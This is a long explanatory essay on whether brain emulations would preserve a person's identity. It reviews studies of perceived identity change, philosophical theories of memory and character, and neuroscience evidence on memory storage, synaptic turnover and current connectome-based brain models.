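Relatives of people with brain diseases face this question in real life. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) recruited 248 people through online support groups, about three-quarters of whom were the patient's spouse or partner. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages empathy and social restraint, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. Participants answered four questions about identity, including whether the patient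 was "still the same person underneath" and whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger. They also rated how much the patient had changed on 15 moral traits and 15 traits with little connection to morality, such as humour and curiosity.

Frontotemporal dementia disrupted perceived identity the most and ALS the least. The effect size $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. It was 0.45 between the two dementias, 1.05 between Alzheimer's and ALS, and a very large 1.54 between frontotemporal dementia and ALS. The three diseases impaired daily life to a similar degree, so overall severity doesn't explain the ranking.

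A statistical model estimated the effect of each symptom with the others held constant. A rise of one standard deviation in moral change was associated with a rise of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity change. The figure was 0.15 for language loss and indistinguishable from zero for amnesia.

The paper's conclusion that amnesia has no measurable impact on identity is too strong. The main model relied on a single rating of memory loss. A separate model of the Alzheimer's patients used five ratings, and its coefficient for amnesia was 0.28, about half the 0.52 for moral change. The amnesia coefficient was not statistically significant ($p = 0.097$), but with only 114 patients, that result is compatible with anything from no effect to a substantial one. The same relative rated both the patient's morals and the patient's identity, so a wife who already felt estranged from her husband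 may have judged his honesty more harshly.

These participants were judging someone else. Strohminger and Nichols suggested in 2014 that philosophers may have overrated memory because they imagine losing their own memories. If so, Ada might dread becoming C more than becoming D, while her sister would rather have C home.

### A kinder Phineas Gage

Shoemaker and Tobia recount in *Personal Identity* that in 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, who was directing a blasting gang on a railway in Vermont. Gage was sitting in a chair talking when the doctor arrived. He had been mild and responsible, but after the accident he was impulsive and foul-mouthed, and friends said he was "no longer Gage".

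Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, asked whether people would judge Gage's identity the same way if his character had improved instead of worsened. He randomly assigned 140 people to read about either a kind Phineas who becomes cruel or a cruel Phineas who becomes kind. In both stories, one character, Art, thinks Phineas is the same person but has changed, while another, Bart, thinks Phineas has died and someone else now exists. On a scale from 1 (agree with Art) to 7 (agree with Bart), the average was 3.26 when Phineas got worse and 2.61 when he got better ($d = 0.36$).

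A second experiment, with another 140 people, used an example of Parfit's. A young Russian socialist plans to give his land to the peasants, and asks his wife to regard him as gone if he ever loses his ideals. Participants leaned further towards Bart when the man lost his socialist ideals (3.63) than when he at first opposed giving the land away and later came to support it (2.85).

All four averages are on Art's side of the scale, so participants on the whole still thought of a corrupted man as the same man. The direction of the change has a modest effect, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to measure fidelity by such judgements. If Ada was stingy, a generous emulation of her is as inaccurate as a stingy emulation of a generous woman. Yet people who knew Ada might welcome her emulation as the real Ada, while people who knew the generous woman might reject hers.

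### Different, or gone?

In *Nothing Personal* (2018), Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argue that most of this research isn't about identity, because the experiments fail to separate being the same person from being similar. We might call a friend "a different person" after a year abroad without thinking that the friend who left and the friend who came back are two people.

De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, reply that similarity can't explain why judgments of identity depend on whether a change is for better or worse, because a man who becomes kind changes as much as one who becomes cruel. They think people believe that everyone has a morally good essence, or "true self", and therefore see a man who improves as more himself and a man who goes bad as no longer the same person. People do seem to hold this belief. Lee and Feldman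 (2025) again found that people see good changes as truer to the self than bad ones, though the effect was about half its original size, according to FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

In a letter replying to De Freitas and colleagues, Starmans and Bloom argue that kindness could be the most important thing about Bob without being necessary for him to exist. If surgeons moved Fred's brain into Bob's body, we would give the patient a new name and legal identity, which nobody does for a man who has turned nasty.

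Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues tested the objection in *One—But Not the Same*. They repeated Tobia's experiment, but also asked how many people the story described, apart from Art, Bart and the doctors. With 268 people in the final analysis, they found nearly the same effect as Tobia ($d = 0.39$), but about 92% answered "one" when Phineas got worse, and 93% when he got better. They also repeated the experiment about Jim's transplant, with 171 people. The difference between losing memories and losing a conscience was $d = 0.29$, compared with 0.58 in the original, and was not statistically significant. Again, about nine in ten counted one person, whether Jim had lost his memories, his conscience or nothing.

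This is strong evidence that most participants who call Phineas "a different person" don't mean that he has ceased to exist. The real Gage's later life also suggests that the accident didn't end his existence. The worst of his changes seem to have been temporary, and he went on to drive stagecoaches in Chile. If he had ceased to exist, his recovery would have had to bring him back into existence.

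In *The moral self and moral duties*, Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020) defend the earlier research by looking at what people think they owe to someone who has changed. They asked 290 people to imagine that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of a stranger and someone close to them, and that there was only enough medicine to save one of the two. When the patients had lost their consciences, 23% of participants would save neither, compared with 5% when the patients had lost their memories and 7% when their minds were unchanged. If we owe special duties to particular people, this weaker sense of duty suggests that participants doubted whether their loved one was still there.

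A simpler explanation is that the patients without a conscience had also stopped caring about the people they used to love, and didn't react when the scientist threatened to torture them. A mother may stop helping a cruel son without doubting that he is her son. A follow-up with 288 people, about whom to care for at home, also failed to repeat the basic effect. Participants rated identity much the same whether the patients had lost their consciences, their memories or nothing.

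Everett and colleagues draw a better argument from Parfit. For Parfit, psychological connectedness includes character and attitudes and comes in degrees, so becoming less like one's earlier self is part of surviving less fully. This would make the ratings relevant to survival. However, connectedness also requires the later traits to depend on the earlier ones, and none of the experiments varied this dependence.

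In *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, Knobe offers a third interpretation, in which people are judging whether someone embodies a person's values, rather than similarity or numerical identity. A physics professor who runs experiments but ignores the evidence is a scientist in one sense, but "not truly a scientist" in another, because she doesn't live up to the values of science. Likewise, the cruel man is obviously Phineas, but he fails to embody Phineas's values. Knobe notes that something can embody a thing's values better than the thing itself does. An emulation could therefore be truer to Ada's ideals than she ever was, but this difference from her would make it a less accurate emulation.

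Popular judgement is therefore good evidence about how families will react. In the dementia study, moral change was associated with worse relationships, and perceived identity change statistically accounted for all of that association. Ada's sister may well feel bereaved if D is callous, whatever philosophers tell her. Such research can also weaken an argument that rests on an intuition by showing that the intuition depends on something irrelevant. Tobia leaves open whether the direction of a change is irrelevant to identity or part of it, and no survey could settle that question.

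The nine in ten who counted one person also don't support the claim that D is Ada. In those stories, a man goes into hospital and the same living body comes out, whereas an emulation does not keep the same living body. Ordinary beliefs about persisting selves may also be unreliable from the start. Collier, following Hume, argues in *Natural belief in persistent selves* that they rest on psychological biases rather than evidence.

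### Memories, stories and commitments

The best philosophical argument for memory is that memories distinguish one individual from all others. Thousands of people are honest, generous and fond of their sisters, but only Ada can remember her wedding from the inside. If C's values match hers, so do those of many strangers. Memory also fits Locke's interest in responsibility, because D can apologise for something Ada did and know what the apology is for. Amnesia is a problem for this view, because nearly everyone thinks that a woman who loses her memories in an accident survives it. A memory theorist must either deny this or accept that something else, such as her character or her brain, makes her the same person.

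Marya Schechtman's narrative view gives memories and values a joint role. In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), she separates the question of which later person is Ada from the question of which actions, experiences and traits are truly hers. She thinks much of what we care about in survival and responsibility depends on the answer to the second. On her view, a person makes experiences her own by fitting them into a story of her life, mostly without putting it into words. She must be able to explain parts of the story when asked, and the story must fit the basic facts.

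C has hardly any life story to tell. The family could supply one, but "I got married in June" is true of C only if C is Ada, which is the question we are trying to answer. D knows the whole story but may struggle to explain why its values changed. Ada might have changed her mind about the house after a quarrel with her sister. D changed its mind because of a fault in the emulation, so if it makes up a quarrel to explain the change, its story is false. D could instead admit the fault and decide to stand by the new values. Jennifer Rowe, in a commentary described in The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"*, suggests that people might be more willing to accept the new Gage as the old one if he consciously embraced his changes.

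Other philosophers treat commitments as central to identity. Harry Frankfurt held that a person's essential nature lies in what she cannot help caring about. He describes a mother who decides it would be best to give up her child for adoption, and then finds that she can't go through with it. In his view, what she can't bring herself to do shows who she is better than her opinions do. If D's altered values include Ada's love for her sister, then on this view D could keep every memory and still lack what was essential to Ada.

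This doesn't automatically favour C. Ada loved her sister, but C may not know who her sister is. C could have all of Ada's warmth and direct none of it at her, so losing enough memories would destroy commitments too. Frankfurt's view also needs to allow for growth. When people lose a faith or fall out of love, we usually say that they changed, not that they were replaced. These people often have reasons for the change, which matters here because D changed only through a malfunction.

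### What a fidelity measure should weight

| View | What to weight most | Which is closer to Ada? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory theories | Memories of particular events that derive from Ada's own experience | D |
| Parfit's connectedness | All direct connections, including both memories and values | Whichever keeps more |
| Narrative view | Events that hold her life story together, and her reasons for acting | Probably D, if it can account for its change |
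| Care-based views | Her deepest commitments, and memories of the people they concern | D if these survived in D, otherwise C, if it still knows those people |
| Popular judgement | Moral traits, then personality and memories of loved ones | C, if D has become callous |
| Bodily views | No weighting makes an emulation Ada | Neither is Ada |

Another approach would set the weights separately for each person. *Beliefs About the Causal Structure of the Self-Concept* proposes that a feature matters more to identity when people believe more of the person's other features depend on it. If Ada is kind because she remembers a lonely childhood, those memories should count for more than they would in someone whose kindness has other causes.

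The choice of weights can easily decide the result. Suppose C scores 10 out of 100 for memory and 90 for values, while D scores 95 and 40. If memory has weight $w$ and values have weight $1 - w$, the totals are

$$C = 10w + 90(1-w) = 90 - 80w, \qquad D = 95w + 40(1-w) = 40 + 55w.$$

They are equal at $w = 50/135$, or about 37%. Below that, C is closer to Ada, and above it, D is.

We could try to estimate memory's weight from the experiments by Strohminger and Nichols, using the average ratings for memories and moral traits. The pill experiment gives memory a weight of $39.2/(39.2 + 60.7)$, or 39%, so D scores higher than C, 61.6 to 58.6. The old-friend experiment gives it just under 37%, so C scores higher, 60.7 to 60.2.

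## How much brain detail memories and character require

The scores for C and D in that calculation were invented. A real emulation's score would depend on which features of a brain hold memories and character, and on how much damage those features can take. An accurate map of the synapses might be enough if they hold nearly everything, but if much of a person lies in the chemistry around them, an emulation with perfect wiring could still have the wrong temperament.

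### What neuroscientists believe

Most neuroscientists think synapses store long-term memories, but they disagree about whether anyone could recover a memory from a map of those synapses. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 researchers from the autumn of 2024. Of these, 33 had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, and 279 had presented work at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. They were 12.1% and 7.3%, respectively, of the people in each group whom the survey emails reached.

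These response rates are low, and about nine in ten respondents came from a single conference. One of the three surveyors, Emil Kendziorra, works for the European Biostasis Foundation, so people keen on brain preservation might have been especially willing to answer. But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have limited this bias.

Most respondents (70.5%) agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details. But only 45.6% agreed that someone could in principle read a specific memory, such as a password, from a static map of the brain, even one that included individual biomolecules, and 32.1% disagreed. When asked what else a reader would need, 46.5% chose recordings of changing activity and 43.0% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states.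 These views are compatible, because synapses could store a memory in a form that no one could interpret without also knowing how the neurons respond.

The survey then described aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which uses chemicals to fix a brain's molecules in place and then cools the brain for very long-term storage. It asked respondents to assume that the procedure had worked perfectly on a laboratory animal. They gave a median probability of 41% that the brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, and 40% that an emulation could in theory reproduce the animal's long-term memory behaviour if the only recordings of activity came from other members of its species. The latter median rose to 62% with recordings from the animal's own brain cells.

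Few respondents held the median view on decoding, because the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The engram researchers gave a lower median than the conference group, 30% against 50%, but there were so few of them that the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.10$). Respondents also tended to assume that their colleagues agreed with them. Their own estimates correlated at 0.76 with their guesses about everybody else's.

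Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that somebody would have emulated at least one member of three species. The medians were:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (a nematode worm) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The 40% figure is therefore a guess, from a profession divided on the question, about what is possible in theory with a perfectly preserved brain. It also covers only memory, since nobody asked the respondents whether an emulation would keep the original's temper or affections.

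### Memories in a silent brain

The best evidence that memories don't depend on continuous electrical activity comes from deeply cooled patients, whom Wiley also cites. If memories did depend on it, a scan of a stopped brain could not capture them. During some operations on the aorta, the body's main artery, surgeons cool the patient and stop the circulation. In *Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, Stecker, Cheung and colleagues (2001) monitored 109 such patients during cooling and found that the brain's electrical activity fell silent at 17.8 °C on average, though the temperature varied a good deal. Only 60% of the patients had reached silence by 18 °C or 30 minutes of cooling, and it was certain only below 12.5 °C or after more than 50 minutes.

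Patients wake up from deep hypothermic circulatory arrest with their memories. Percy, Widman and colleagues (2009), in *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs*, sent questionnaires to people with mentally demanding jobs whose circulation had been stopped for 17 to 54 minutes. On a scale where 3 meant "not much change", the 29 who replied rated themselves 3.01 on average, and their relatives rated them 3.00. Patients who had aortic surgery without circulatory arrest gave almost the same answers.

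Questionnaires can miss small losses, and formal tests do find some. CTSNet's *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function* summarises a study in which 11 of 29 patients had cognitive deficits after circulatory arrest, including a decline in some kinds of memory. But 13 of 33 patients who had surgery without circulatory arrest also had deficits, so the arrest itself was probably not the cause. Cooling also does not always silence the brain completely. *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* reports slow brain waves during the arrest in three of the nine patients with usable recordings. A few slow waves seem unlikely to carry a lifetime of memories, so the evidence that memories are stored in lasting structures is still strong.

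Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite a review which found that drugs that block the making of new proteins disrupt a memory if an animal receives them during or soon after training, but have no effect on recall when given six or more days later. This also suggests that the brain can keep a memory it has formed without continually rebuilding it.

Brain tissue can even start working again after molecular movement has stopped. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) cooled slices of mouse brain to −196 °C, using chemicals that made the tissue solidify as glass instead of forming ice, and stored them for up to a week. After warming, synapses in the hippocampus transmitted signals again and could still undergo long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening that many neuroscientists regard as a basis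 of learning. At one well-studied synapse, responses after stimulation rose to 138% of their earlier level, compared with 158% in fresh slices, a difference that was not statistically significant. The slices therefore kept some capacity for learning, but the team did not test whether they had kept anything the mouse had already learned.

In *Structural brain preservation* (2024), McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues conclude from evidence of this kind that stable structures hold long-term memories and personality. Short-term memory probably depends on passing activity, so a preserved Ada might not remember being wheeled into the laboratory. The evidence doesn't show which structures matter, because a surgeon who stops the heart for half an hour leaves nearly every receptor, ion channel and protein in place along with the synapses. For this reason, McKenzie and colleagues want preservation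 to keep a "biomolecule-annotated connectome", meaning the wiring together with the molecules that determine how it behaves. They add that nobody has yet published a procedure that reliably preserves a whole human connectome well enough to be traced.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) argues that a map of the brain's wiring would miss much of what makes somebody a particular person. A connectome, in Mandelbaum's sense of a bare anatomical diagram, omits hormones and neuromodulators such as serotonin and dopamine. These chemicals act on every neuron and synapse in *C. elegans*, and in nervous systems generally they can make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts or switch a whole circuit on or off. Drugs provide similar evidence in humans. A sedative calms a patient within minutes, and Mandelbaum quotes two leading supporters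 of connectomics who concede that drugs do this "probably without any modification to the connectome".

Being calm is a psychological state, so wiring alone does not determine a person's psychological state. Mandelbaum extends the point to lasting traits. Many people think of themselves as energetic or patient, and he asks whether a connectome would duplicate you if it were "a sickly sloth" while you are full of energy and ideas. He also worries that an emulation might want nothing, and so do nothing, if wanting something involves feeling a certain way and feelings depend on the missing chemistry. On many theories of the mind, a being without desires can't have beliefs either.

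The argument is weaker when it moves from moods to traits. The effect of a sedative shows that the same wiring can support different moods at different times, but that isn't evidence that two people with the same wiring, receptors and dopamine-releasing cells could differ in lasting temperament. If someone was patient for forty years, something stable kept them patient, and a scan that recorded molecules as well as wiring might detect it.

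Mandelbaum thinks his opponents have only two options. They can accept that consciousness requires our particular biology, in which case a computer could not have it. Or they can hold that the parts that matter are smaller than neurons, in which case an emulation needs far more data, perhaps down to every molecule. But there are many levels of detail between neurons and single molecules. At level 6 of Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, for example, a modeller can represent dopamine as a concentration that rises and falls in each region without tracking each molecule.

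Mandelbaum has a good case against the claim that wiring is enough, but a much weaker one against emulation in general. He also points to a likely way for an emulation to fail. If a laboratory recorded all of Ada's synapses but had to guess at her neuromodulators, the emulation might remember her wedding perfectly but differ from her in energy and anxiety.

### How much a living brain changes

A living brain also changes, and its normal rate of change is a natural standard for judging errors in an emulation. Most excitatory synapses in the mammalian brain sit on dendritic spines, tiny protrusions from a neuron's branches. Pfeiffer, Poll and colleagues (2018), in *Chronic 2P-STED imaging reveals high turnover of dendritic spines in the hippocampus*, used a high-resolution microscope to image the same branches in living mice three times over four days. They found that 78.1% of the original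 spines remained after two days and 60.8% after four. New spines appeared at the same rate as old ones disappeared, so the density stayed at about 2.3 spines per micrometre.

At that pace, a mouse loses nearly 12% of the spines on these branches every day, so it would lose the 5% missing from Emulation A in about ten hours. The figures come from only 14 branches in three mice, and the hippocampus may be unusually changeable. But spines also come and go in other brain regions. *Stability and dynamics of dendritic spines in macaque prefrontal cortex* tracked this turnover in macaques for two weeks.

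The brain activity that represents a particular place or smell also drifts. In 2013, Yaniv Ziv and colleagues followed place cells in mice, which are hippocampal neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. The mice explored the same familiar place for weeks, yet the sets of cells that represented it on any two days overlapped by only about 15–25%. The cells in the overlap kept firing at the same spots, which was enough to preserve an accurate map. In 2021, Carl Schoonover and colleagues found that responses to odours in the mouse's smell cortex changed faster than expected. A program trained to identify odours from the neurons' responses on the first day performed little better than chance on their responses 32 days later.

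The brain's everyday changes suggest an argument for tolerating scanning errors. Ada survives these changes and keeps her long-term memories, so a smaller error should do no more harm than a day of living. McKenzie and colleagues similarly argue that natural change allows some leniency in reconstructing a preserved brain.

An obvious objection is that the brain regulates its own changes, while nothing regulates a scan's errors. In Pfeiffer and colleagues' mice, spine gains balanced losses. *A subpopulation of cortical VIP-expressing interneurons with highly dynamic spines* reports the same balance in another type of neuron for up to 54 days, and infers that the brain actively maintains it. A scanner that overlooks synapses causes losses with no gains to offset them.

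The brain also loses some spines more readily than others. The spines that Pfeiffer and colleagues saw in all three sessions had larger heads, and a larger head generally means a stronger synapse. About half of these lasting spines were mushroom-shaped, compared with 7% of the short-lived ones. In 2009, Guang Yang, Feng Pan and Wen-Biao Gan found that a small fraction of the spines mice grow during new experiences last for most of their lives, and they proposed that these hold lifelong memories. Random errors would destroy such spines as readily as any others, so A might lose, all at once, synapses that Ada's brain would have kept for decades.

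The strength of this reply depends on which errors the scanner makes. If it mostly misses small, weak synapses, which seems likely, its errors will resemble natural turnover much more closely than A's random losses do. An emulation that can learn might also restore the balance once it is running, as a brain does after minor damage, but Emulation B could not because it has no plasticity. Some errors, however, have no natural counterpart of any size. If a scan fails to detect one type of receptor, the error affects all the cells that use that receptor, and in the same direction, so a comparison with daily turnover gives no reassurance.

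The natural standard is also less strict than it looks, because people forget things in ordinary life. Nobody tested what the mice remembered before and after those four days. If turnover is part of how they forget, an emulation that meets the standard will still have lost something, though no more than Ada would have lost anyway.

### The same rhythm from different circuits

Even if an emulation perfectly matched a brain's normal activity, that would not prove it had the right synaptic strengths and cell properties. The clearest evidence comes from a small circuit that produces the pyloric rhythm, a steady rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, each with a different combination of synaptic strengths and cell properties. Widely different combinations produced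 practically the same rhythm.

Real animals also differ in this way. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports that many of the stomach circuit's important parameters vary two- to sixfold between individuals, all with healthy rhythms. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* describes similar variation in 47 model networks of part of the hippocampus, all of which could keep similar inputs apart. Their synaptic weights varied enormously, and some networks lacked connections that others had.

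This partly helps emulation, because many settings can be wrong without visible effect if others make up for them. But errors that cancel out under normal conditions may not do so under stress. In *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013) isolated the pacemaker neurons of a crab that normally lives at 8–24 °C and warmed them from 7 °C to 31 °C. At moderate temperatures, the pacemakers behaved much like one another. Above 23 °C, some sped up, some slowed down, and many stopped.

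Reproducing behaviour under stress is also much harder. *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* reports that model circuits can keep their rhythm over a range of temperatures, but only with suitable values for 31 conductances and 24 temperature sensitivities, which are practically impossible to find by chance. A modeller who fitted the circuit only at 10 °C would reproduce the rhythm at that temperature but probably not its response to warming.

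Fear, exhaustion and alcohol all change the chemical conditions in which brain circuits work. An emulation fitted to recordings of a person on quiet days might match her behavior for months, then react to a death in the family as she never would have. People often judge character by how someone behaves in a crisis, so such errors could matter more than their rarity suggests.

Population averages are especially risky when different combinations of settings produce the same behaviour. Jorge Golowasch and colleagues showed in 2002 that averaging the settings of several model neurons that behave alike may produce a neuron that behaves unlike any of them. Each neuron's settings work only in combination. Emulation C, whose synaptic strengths are all averages, might therefore not work at all, rather than behaving like a bland, typical person.

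Recordings from the original brain could narrow down the possibilities. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, using pairs of artificial networks. A "teacher" network stood in for a real brain. A "student" network had the teacher's exact wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how strongly each one responds to input. After they trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, it predicted the activity of the rest well above chance, including when the teacher was based on real fly circuits, but the same method failed without the wiring.

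They also found that the number of neurons someone has to record depends on the dimensionality of the activity (roughly, the number of independent patterns it combines), not on the size of the network. This is encouraging, since nobody could record all 86 billion neurons in a human brain one by one. It also supports the survey respondents who became more optimistic when they could assume recordings from the same animal. A related model in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp et al., 2024) already predicts the activity of real neurons well.

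Emulating a person would be much harder, because the student received an error-free map and only had to reproduce activity of the kind it had trained on. Recordings of Ada reading in a hospital bed would contain few of the patterns her brain produces when she is grieving or in love, so they would not determine the settings those patterns depend on. Her brain would also drift over time, so a recording from ten years before the scan might not fit the brain that the laboratory maps.

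### Removing synapses from a model memory

A simple model makes it possible to calculate what random synapse loss does to memory. In 1982, the physicist John Hopfield described a network of $N$ neurons, each either active ($+1$) or inactive ($-1$). A memory is a pattern of activity across the whole network. To store $P$ random patterns, the strength of the connection between neurons $i$ and $j$ is set to

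$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P} \xi_i^{\mu}\,\xi_j^{\mu},$$

where $\xi_i^{\mu}$ is the state of neuron $i$ in pattern $\mu$. Two neurons that are usually in the same state get a positive connection, and two that usually differ get a negative one. Each neuron then repeatedly adds up its inputs and takes the sign of the total. If the network starts near a stored pattern, it normally settles into it, much as a few notes can bring back a whole song.

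Suppose the network is in one of its stored patterns. The input to each neuron has two parts. One is a signal of size 1, which pushes the neuron towards its correct state. The other is noise from the remaining patterns, with a typical size of $\sqrt{P/N}$. Now delete synapses at random, keeping a fraction $c$. The contributions to the signal all push the same way, so the signal shrinks to $c$. The contributions to the noise push in random directions and partly cancel, so the noise shrinks only to $\sqrt{cP/N}$. The signal-to-noise ratio becomes

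$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{cP/N}} = \sqrt{c}\,\sqrt{\frac{N}{P}}.$$

Losing 10% of the synapses therefore reduces the ratio by about 5%, since $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$. In a network of 1,000 neurons with 50 memories, the ratio falls from 4.47 to 4.24. The chance that a given neuron switches to the wrong state rises from about 4 to about 11 in a million, which hardly matters.

A nearly full network is much more fragile, because each wrong neuron sends misleading signals to the others. Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated in 1985 that a very large Hopfield network can hold about 138 patterns per 1,000 neurons. Just below that limit, the network recalls each pattern with under 2% of its neurons wrong. Above it, errors spread until the network settles into a state that only faintly resembles the memory. Sompolinsky soon extended the theory to networks with missing synapses, and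 it gives these limits:

| Synapses kept | Signal-to-noise ratio | Most patterns per 1,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 138 |
| 95% | 97.5% | 133 |
| 90% | 94.9% | 128 |
| 75% | 86.6% | 114 |
| 50% | 70.7% | 87 |

Suppose the network stores 130 patterns per 1,000 neurons. It can still recall them after losing 5% of its synapses, the damage in emulation A, but after losing 10% it can recall none of them properly. If it stored only 50 patterns per 1,000 neurons, it could lose half of its synapses and still recall them. So the share of synapses an emulation keeps does not by itself determine how much it remembers.

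In the model, a crude measurement of Ada's own synapses would also be far more useful than a precise average across many people. If a scan recorded only whether each of her connections was positive or negative, and set them all to the same size, the signal-to-noise ratio would fall by about 20% and the limit would be about 102 patterns. Most lightly loaded networks would still recall their patterns. If a modeller instead replaced every connection with an average over many people with unrelated memories, the positive and negative values would cancel and nothing would remain to recall.

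Brains differ from Hopfield networks in ways that could make them more or less resistant to damage. Every neuron in the model connects to every other, so which neurons connect carries no information, whereas in a brain it may be a large part of the memory. C would then have more information to draw on than the model suggests. Real memories also overlap, and a brain can let old ones fade as it stores new ones, rather than having recall collapse when it is full. But the calculation assumes that losses are random and evenly spread, and scanning errors often concentrate in particular cells. Nobody knows how close a human brain is to its capacity. A temperament also isn't a pattern that a network retrieves from a cue, so the square-root rule can't estimate whether A was as patient as Ada, even if A recalled everything she knew.

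## What brain emulations capture today

Small animals offer the best chance of finding out how much detail an emulation needs. Researchers can map a fruit fly's whole brain, run a rough model of it on a single graphics processor, and check the model against living flies. Current fly models capture a good deal about how signals travel through a few well-studied circuits, such as those for feeding and grooming, but very little of what distinguishes one fly from another.

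### The minimum for an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum standard that separates emulations from simulations. Their report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives five requirements for a "minimal brain emulation":

1. It includes nearly all of the brain's neurons.
2. Its connections come from an accurate connectome that shows individual synapses.
3. It represents different types of cell.
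4. Its neurons are at least "point neurons", which have no shape but add up their inputs and fire when the total is high enough.
5. It runs on the time scale of a neuron's spikes, which last about a thousandth of a second.

In the September 2025 text of their report, Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as covering the whole brain if it includes 90% of the neurons. The threshold on the website is 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. They also rate models on plasticity and neuromodulation, but a model can qualify without either.

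A model that meets the standard may still not be faithful to the brain it came from, because the standard covers only the kinds of parts a model has. Faithfulness depends on how well the model's predictions match measurements of the real brain. Two models that meet the standard could share Ada's wiring and use the same type of artificial neuron but differ in the strength of every synapse, so they might behave like two different people.

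Meeting the standard doesn't establish how close an emulation is to Ada. B could qualify even though it can't learn, and C could qualify even though none of its synaptic strengths are hers. A is the most likely to fail, because its connectome lacks 5% of her synapses, yet it may be closer to her than B or C.

### Five brains

Zanichelli and colleagues track five species. The table shows the situation in September 2025. The storage figures assume a scan at 10-nanometre resolution in every direction, with two bytes per point.

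| Species | Neurons | Wiring | Single neurons recorded at once | Storage for a full scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode worm | 300 | About ten complete connectomes | About half | 4–12 terabytes (whole body) |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole-brain scans, with proofreading unfinished | About 80% | 160 terabytes |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete for a female brain and for a male brain with its nerve cord | Those in the upper part of the brain | 80 terabytes |
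| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million | 1 exabyte (a million terabytes) |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, or less than 0.0001% of the brain | About 100 with one probe | 2–2.8 zettabytes (2,000–2,800 exabytes) |

Software found about 16,000 cells in the small piece of human brain, but people had fully proofread only 104 of them. The storage problem looks easier to solve, since one compression method shrinks such images up to 128-fold without spoiling the tracing of neurons. At that maximum, a scan of a whole human brain would take up roughly 16–22 exabytes.

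Money is a bigger obstacle. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent zebrafish work costs about $100 per neuron. At the zebrafish rate, a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion and a human one $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fish's. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the report, projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030. It estimates that a complete emulation project would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars for an insect-sized brain and a billion or more for a mouse brain. Imaging is also slow. At present speeds, imaging a whole human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel.

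Recording a living brain will remain hard even if scanning gets cheaper. Most large recordings use calcium imaging, in which neurons carry a fluorescent protein that brightens when they are active. The method covers many cells but is slow. In zebrafish it captures about one image of the brain per second, roughly a hundred times too slow for the fastest neurons. In mice, light scatters so much that microscopes can't pick out single cells deeper than about 1.5 millimetres. Electrodes are fast enough but reach few cells. Zanichelli and colleagues expect nobody will ever record every neuron in a human brain, so a modeller would have to infer most of what Ada's neurons do from their structure and molecules.

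The worm *C. elegans* shows how hard it is to infer a brain's activity from its wiring. Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986, but no one has yet fully emulated its nervous system. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. BAAIWorm, one of the most complete worm models, simulates 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons and reproduces its zigzag crawl towards food.

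Another group trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring. The networks could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting about two minutes would require recordings from some 8,400 worms. Researchers can pool data from many worms because worms are so alike, but they would have only one Ada to record.

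### Two models of the fly's brain

Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the female fly's connectome into a working model with very few further assumptions. Each neuron is "leaky integrate-and-fire": incoming signals raise its voltage, the voltage leaks away over time, and the neuron fires if it reaches a threshold. All the neurons have the same electrical properties. The effect of neuron $j$ on neuron $i$ is

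$$w_{ij} = W\,s_j\,n_{ij},$$

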